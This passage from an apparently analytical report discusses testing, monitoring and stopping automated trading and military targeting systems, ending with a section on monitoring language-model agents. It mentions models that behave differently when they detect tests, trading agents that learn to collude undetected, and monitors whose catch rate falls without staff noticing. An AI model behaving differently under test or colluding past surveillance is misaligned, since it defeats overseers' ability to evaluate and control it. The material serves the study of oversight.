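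Testing whether the system will fire on friendly aircraft is much harder. If each of about 60 Patriot units had seen each of the 41,000 sorties once, there would have been nearly 2.5 million sightings. To expect fewer than one mistaken shooting, the Army would have needed a failure rate below 1 in 2.5 million. Demonstrating that rate would have taken more than seven million test sightings without a mistaken shooting. No army could fly that many trials, so most would have to be simulated, and they would measure the failure rate in the simulation rather than in combat.

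The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers run 300 scenarios 100 times each on software that always responds to a given scenario in the same way, only 300 of the 30,000 results count as independent trials, and the limit is 1% rather than 1 in 10,000. Repeating a scenario is more useful for a language model, whose answers vary, but it does not test situations that are missing from the list.

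### Updates, new conditions and opponents

A system's test results may not hold after it is changed. When programmers change one rule in a fixed-rule system, they can rerun the old tests and concentrate on the parts the change affects, although they can easily overlook one, as happened with Power Peg. Retraining a neural network can alter all of its weights at once, so good results from the old version are only a rough guide to the new one. A firm that retrained its model every week and wanted to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would need 30,000 new trials a week. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 required new tests after such changes, which is a heavy burden if a weapon needs frequent updates to keep up with an enemy.

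Older systems change too. In 2005 a Defense Science Board task force described a plan to replace the Patriot missile system's software and components gradually over about ten years. During that time, crews would use many combinations of old and new parts, each with its own possible faults. The task force called the process challenging and wanted each component proven before it was added to the system.

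New conditions weaken the result even if the system stays the same. Let q be the share of real uses that differ so much from the tests that nobody knows how the system will behave. In the worst case it fails in all of them, and the limit on its failure rate becomes

(1 − q) × 3 ÷ n + q.

If q is 1%, the limit stays above 1% even after a billion clean trials. Testers would then learn more from a few trials in the unfamiliar conditions than from any number of further trials in the familiar ones.

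Testing is harder when a system has opponents, because they look for the conditions in which it fails. Suppose a classifier misclassifies one input in a million. 30,000 random trials have a 97% chance of missing every such input, but an enemy who finds one can use it every time. The average failure rate is then almost irrelevant, and red teams are more useful than random tests.

Red teams cannot easily tell how many weaknesses they have missed, but two teams working separately can estimate the number. If one finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the second team has found half of what the first team found. If its 15 are also half of all the weaknesses, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, which leaves about five. The true number left is probably higher, since both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

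Breeden cited evidence that some language models behave differently in tests and in real use. If a model can tell the two apart, 30,000 trials without a failure may show only how it behaves when it detects a test. Testers can make a trial more realistic, for example by giving a trading agent live prices while blocking its orders from reaching the exchange. The agent may still detect that its orders never move the price.

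## Monitoring and stopping systems in use

No affordable test can rule out every rare failure, so trading firms and armed forces also watch their systems in use and keep ways to stop them. Stock markets have the most developed safeguards. An order must pass checks at the broker and the exchange before it becomes a trade, and regulators can study the records for years afterwards.

### Checks before an order leaves the broker

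Most traders reach an American exchange through a broker. The SEC's market access rule, which Knight Capital broke in 2012, requires the broker to check every order automatically before sending it. The checks must reject an order if its price or size is far from normal, if it looks like an accidental duplicate, or if it would put a customer or the broker over a limit on total credit or capital.

A size check blocks the order when a trader types 1,000,000 instead of 1,000. A limit on the total across all orders matters more for faulty software, because a program stuck in a loop may send thousands of orders that each look normal. None of these checks can catch a badly designed strategy that stays within the limits. For example, the fund that sold 75,000 futures contracts in the Flash Crash intended to sell that many.

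The SEC identified two controls relevant to Knight's fault that the firm lacked. One would have compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router had already bought them in five lots of 200, this control would have blocked a sixth. The other would have linked the account where the unwanted trades accumulated to automatic limits on the firm's total exposure.

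If these checks fail, a firm can use its kill switch, which immediately cancels all its unfilled orders on every venue. European and British rules require trading firms to have this ability. Cancelling orders does not undo trades, though, and it can leave a firm exposed. For example, a market maker that has just bought shares and was about to resell them is left holding them. Staff therefore have good reason to hesitate before using a kill switch, even though a delay can lose the firm a lot of money.

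### What a delay costs

Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of $10.2 million a minute. The table applies that average to different stopping times.

| Time until trading stops | Loss at Knight's average rate |
|---|---|
| 1 second | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million |

If staff need five minutes to notice a problem and another ten to agree on a response, waiting for them would cost $143 million more, at Knight's average rate of loss, than a limit that acts after one minute. The true difference could be larger or smaller, because the losses did not build up evenly and also depended on the prices at which Knight later sold its unwanted shares.

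A limit on holdings can act even sooner than a limit on losses, because a firm knows at once what it has bought but a loss appears only after prices move. Knight ended the morning with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both the shares it had bought and those it owed, or about $2.5 million for every second of trading. At that rate, the account's $2 million limit would have stopped the router in under a second if Knight had enforced it automatically, and a $100 million limit would have stopped it in about 41 seconds.

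Automatic stops also interrupt healthy trading. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm has one false alarm a month and loses $50,000 in business each time, for a total of $600,000 a year. Automatic stops would still save the firm money if they prevented one loss of $143 million every 238 years. A market maker that other traders rely on might lose much more from an unnecessary stop, but false alarms would have to be very costly to justify waiting for a person to intervene.

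### Price bands and market-wide halts

Exchanges have their own safeguards because they cannot rely on every firm's controls. Since 2013, American exchanges have kept each share's trades within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, typically 5% either side for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. These bands would have prevented the one-cent trades in Accenture during the Flash Crash, whatever had caused them.

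A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all shares. In the United States, trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The breaker can limit the damage when different firms' trades interact to drive prices down. No firm would notice this from its own accounts, because every firm may be within its limits while prices collapse. All four halts under these rules happened in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

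| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Order checks at the broker | Typing errors and runaway programs | Bad strategies that stay within the limits |
| Kill switch | Faults that a person or a monitor has noticed | Trades already made |
| Price bands | Absurd prices in one share | Losses at ordinary prices |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | A fall across the whole market | Trouble in a few shares |
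| Surveillance of past trades | Manipulation spread over many orders | Harm that leaves no suspicious pattern |

### Halts that made trading harder

On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, American share prices dropped so fast at the opening that the new price bands repeatedly halted trading. SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

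The halts contributed to the fall in fund prices. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. That morning, trading in many shares had not started or was paused, so arbitrageurs could not tell what the funds were worth or trade the shares to protect themselves. Many stayed out of the market, and some funds fell by more than 30% although the shares they held had fallen much less.

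The bands also slowed the recovery. Suppose a fund worth $100 reopens at $70 with a band of 10%. Its price can rise only to $77 before another pause. If it reopens at the top of the band each time, it needs three pauses, or 15 minutes, before it can trade at $100 again. Each band worked as designed, but nobody would have found their combined effect by testing one share at a time. Exchanges later changed the way they reopen trading after a pause.

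In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5%, and closed the market for the day if it moved 7%. The index fell past both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January, within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, saying that it had done more harm than good and had drawn prices towards the thresholds.

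In what economists call the magnet effect, traders who expect a trading halt sell early to avoid being trapped, which brings the halt closer. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues showed how this can happen even if nobody panics. In their model, optimistic investors borrow to buy shares. They cannot safely keep their loans while the market is closed, so they have to sell to more pessimistic investors before it shuts. Because everyone expects these sales to lower the price, prices fall sooner and swing more as they near the threshold that triggers a halt.

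Some of the trouble with China's circuit breaker came from putting its thresholds too close together. If prices move at random, the chance of a further fall of d before the close is roughly twice the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds d ÷ σ, where σ is the volatility for the rest of the day. With σ at 2.5%, a market that has fallen 5% has a 42% chance of falling another two points and reaching the second threshold. The American thresholds are six points apart, and the chance of falling that much further at the same volatility is about 2%.

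However, random movement cannot explain the speed of the second fall. On 7 January prices reached the 7% threshold about two minutes after trading resumed, but at that volatility they would typically move by only 0.2% in that time. Traders may have rushed to sell before the market closed, or sell orders may have built up during the pause. The evidence from the Chinese episode is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

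A working group of American exchanges and trading firms found no significant magnet effect in March 2020 and concluded that the halts had calmed the market. Its members had helped run the system they were judging, but their conclusion is consistent with the fact that the market never reached the 13% threshold on any of the four days when trading was halted. On three of those days, prices hit the first threshold within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a magnet effect to appear. The evidence therefore supports widely spaced thresholds more than circuit breakers in general.

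### Surveillance of recorded trades

Surveillance programs search trading records for manipulation that limits on single orders would miss. A typical spoofing alert looks for a trader who posts large sell orders, buys a small amount and then cancels the sell orders. A high cancellation rate alone is weak evidence of spoofing, because an honest market maker may cancel 90% of its orders. The spoofer Navinder Sarao cancelled more than 99% of his large orders.

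American law defines spoofing as placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, so investigators also need evidence of the trader's intent. In Sarao's case, they had his requests for a program that would cancel orders when the price came close. Such evidence takes time to gather, and the charges came almost five years after the Flash Crash. Surveillance can help deter and punish manipulation, but it seldom stops manipulation on the day it happens.

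Market surveillance may miss learned collusion. Cartel investigators look for messages or meetings, and the simulated traders that learned to limit competition had neither. Their orders were also genuine, so a spoofing alert would not flag them. An alert that compares today's trading with last year's would also fail if the programs were already colluding then. European and British market-abuse rules cover trades that give misleading signals, whatever the trader intended, but a program that places smaller orders than it would under competition gives no obvious false signal.

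Kitco's *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks* (2024) reported a warning from Hall, the Bank of England committee member, that AI agents might collude illegally in ways that people would find hard to detect. He wanted firms to test their models extensively against each other. This would be better than testing each model alone, but rival firms will not readily share their models, so a regulator or an exchange might have to host the tests.

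### A kill switch for every AI agent

At present each firm can stop its own AI agents, and an exchange can halt trading for everyone. In her June 2026 speech to the European Central Bank forum, Breeden asked whether markets need something in between, a guardrail that would limit or stop trading across the market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She raised this as a question for research and did not propose a rule. She also said that keeping a person in the loop for every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic, which makes automatic limits more important.

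She thought herding would be more dangerous if agents' objectives had drifted from those their owners gave them, but noted that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. In November, the Bank's warning about agents also covered payments and investment services, according to Business Quarter.

Hall returned to the subject that month, saying that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The risk to liquidity is also a reason to be careful with a kill switch. If agents have become important market makers, switching them off removes buyers when they are most needed.

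Suppose investors are trying to sell 10,000 shares and there are buy orders for only 8,000. AI agents account for 6,000 of the shares on sale and 5,000 of the buy orders. Switching the agents off leaves 4,000 shares on sale and orders for 3,000, so the gap narrows from 2,000 to 1,000. If agents had placed 7,000 of the buy orders, switching them off would leave orders for only 1,000 shares and widen the gap to 3,000. Switching agents off reduces selling pressure only when they are selling more than they are buying, and whoever controls the switch would have to know within seconds whether they are.

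Identifying the agents is also difficult. European and British firms already record which algorithm was responsible for an order, but this record does not show whether the algorithm is a language model or a simple formula. An agent might also advise a person, who then places the order by hand. The Bank of England has noted the growing power of open-weight models, which anyone can download. No single provider could switch off all the copies of such a model, so the exchanges or the trading firms would have to do it.

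A switch could also create a magnet effect if agents or their owners sold early to avoid being trapped. An attacker might also trigger it deliberately. Gradual limits avoid some of these problems. In Kohli's simulation of savings agents, a moderate cap on their share of trading, combined with slower trades and varied risk settings, reduced severe falls without stopping the agents altogether. No real market has tried either approach on AI agents.

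### Checks on a military target

Target data goes out of date as buildings change use. If 2% of sites change use each year, a one-year-old entry has a 2% chance of being wrong and a ten-year-old entry about 18%. A system can record when someone last verified each target and warn staff once that date is too old.

The Pentagon apparently had such warnings before the Minab strike. Three anonymous sources told CNN that its target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen wrote in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war. Central Command did not respond to The New Arab. If the sources are right,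 commanders knew that much of the data was old, so the software is less likely to have misled them by making an outdated record look fresh.

A warning that appears on most targets is easy to ignore, as Knight's unread emails were, but checking the targets need not take long. If 600 of 1,000 planned targets carried a warning and each took half an hour to check, 20 analysts could finish in 15 hours. The United States chose when to start this war, so it could probably have spared the time for fixed sites such as the Minab base. A stricter system would work much like a broker's order limit, blocking any fixed target with an old verification date until an analyst had checked it or a named commander had overridden the block and given a reason.

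Even the old images that planners reportedly used were taken after the Iranians had fenced off the school, so newer images alone might not have been enough. Somebody also had to compare the image with the label. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* quoted Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer at CSIS, who said the lesson was to review target lists "periodically and more closely".

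No-strike lists provide another check. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* describes a map that outlines potential targets in yellow, and schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. This makes listed schools easy to see but doesn't protect schools missing from the list. The Decoder reported that some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. The Minab school had a website and a local business listing, so this check could well have flagged it. An enemy could abuse this check by listing a barracks as a school, which is a good reason to have a person investigate each mismatch.

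Confidence warnings alert crews to doubtful identifications. If software gives 200 objects a confidence of 90%, about 180 of its labels should be correct. If only 150 are, the crew should treat 90% as 75%. Even an accurate score applies only to the question the model was trained to answer, so software can identify a building with a score near 100% without any evidence of who is inside. Crews also need to know when their equipment has failed, and the Gettysburg's crew did not know that theirs had.

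People with the authority to abort a strike have a last chance to stop it after launch. Recent versions of the Tomahawk can take new instructions by satellite in flight, and a missile fired from 500 miles away is in the air for close to an hour. Someone still has to discover the mistake in that time, and at Minab the missiles probably landed too close together for anyone to learn of the first impact and stop the second missile.

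### How Central Command changed its checks

By September 2026, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has added more open-source information about civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

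Maven still cannot correct the official databases, and Pentagon officials say it does not add or remove targets on its own. These restrictions limit the damage if the software is wrong, but an analyst who resolves a flag in Maven may leave the old entry in the official database for the next user. A similar gap between systems kept the 2019 note about the school from reaching the people who needed it.

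How much AI helps in checking intelligence depends on where it gets its information. Suppose human reviewers miss one wrongly labelled building in 20 and the software misses one in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 200. If the software relies on the same outdated entries as the reviewers, it may miss every building they miss, and together they would still miss one in 20. The open-source information is therefore probably the most valuable of the changes. Automation bias could cancel some of the gain if analysts look less carefully at targets that Maven has not flagged.

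No published figures show whether the changes work, and some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could cause deadly mistakes. A simple test would be to label 100 known schools as military buildings in a copy of the target database and count how many Maven flags. If it flagged all 100, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 3%, by the rule of three. The military could also publish how many flags had led it to cancel or change a strike, without naming the targets.

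### Learning from a strike that went wrong

After a strike, analysts carry out a battle damage assessment in three stages. For Minab, the first two stages took less than a week. They covered basic questions, such as what the missiles had hit, and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen reported that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, though sources said it almost always begins immediately after a noteworthy strike.

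An American official told CNN that an investigation from outside Central Command was meant to replace the third stage, and that the two could not run together. Another CNN source disagreed. The official said the investigator had submitted findings in April, but further study had delayed the result because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Only a few officers had access to the interviews.

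An independent investigation is a sensible way to assign blame, but keeping its evidence secret stops other planners from learning from it. According to O'Connor, US forces had hit 13,000 targets by the end of the first month. If the pace was even, they hit about 10,000 of those after the first week, when officials already suspected that old data was to blame. Officials could have sent every targeting team a short warning without waiting for a finding about fault.

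*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary published by Foreign Policy In Focus, criticises the lack of a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. The Pentagon had made Maven a formal long-term programme in March, within weeks of the Minab strike. Armed forces would object that a general pause helps the enemy, who might stage an incident to cause one. A narrower rule could pause strikes only on targets that share the suspected fault. After Minab, such a rule would have paused strikes on fixed sites with old verification dates, but forces could still have fired at incoming missiles.

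### Detecting drift

A system can also get worse gradually, without any single event to investigate. Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives or in the results it produces. One common measure of drift in the inputs is the population stability index. Analysts sort past and recent data into groups, and for each group they calculate

(recent share − past share) × ln(recent share ÷ past share).

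The index is the sum over all groups. This example is for a trading model that learned mostly from quiet markets.

| Daily price movement | Share of training days | Share of recent days | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 40% | 0.17 |
| Medium | 25% | 35% | 0.03 |
| Large | 5% | 25% | 0.32 |

The total is 0.52, and analysts commonly treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift. The index shows that the model is working in conditions that were rare in its training data, but not whether it is making more mistakes. A cautious firm might cut the model's trading limits until it finds out.

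Firms can monitor outputs too, for instance by tracking how often a model recommends selling. Accuracy is the most direct measure, but changes in it take time to detect. Suppose a model that normally predicts the direction of a price correctly 55% of the time drops to 50%, no better than a coin toss. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 600 trades to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A firm that makes 1,000 trades a day could reach that number before the market closes, whereas one that makes ten a day would need 12 weeks. Armed forces often find it harder to measure accuracy, because they may never learn whether a target label was right.

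Drift monitors would have missed some of the failures described earlier. At Minab the building changed while its database entry stayed the same, so the software's input showed no drift. A firm can catch problems like Knight's missed server or the altered models at Two Sigma without statistics, by comparing a digital fingerprint of the approved software with that of the running version. Any difference shows that someone has changed the code or settings, even if the results still look normal.

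### Monitoring language-model agents

An AI agent needs closer monitoring because it chooses its own intermediate steps. Developers now often use a second language model to monitor the agent. This model reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it takes effect. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The primer lists financial services among the high-stakes settings where agents may operate, and adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

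The institute tests frontier models before their release and has been tracking how well they can be monitored. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. It also reported that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended, and that one recent incident happened during the institute's own testing. These results concern frontier models in general and do not measure how trading or targeting agents behave.

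A firm might not notice its monitor getting worse. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, one of them harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Staff see about 101 alerts a day, of which 100 are false. If a new version of the agent is harder to read and the monitor catches only 60% of its harmful actions, staff still see about 101 alerts a day. The firm would detect the decline only through planted tests, in which it has an agent attempt a forbidden action and checks whether the monitor reacts.

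Limits outside the agent are more dependable because they work even when nobody can follow its reasoning. A broker's cap on orders, for example, works as long as the agent cannot change it. But such limits cover only harm that can be expressed as a number, such as the size of a position. A trading agent can act on a forbidden tip while staying within its limits, and a targeting agent may misdescribe a building when it summarises an old file. Catching those mistakes still requires a monitor or a person who can compare the agent's work with an independent source.
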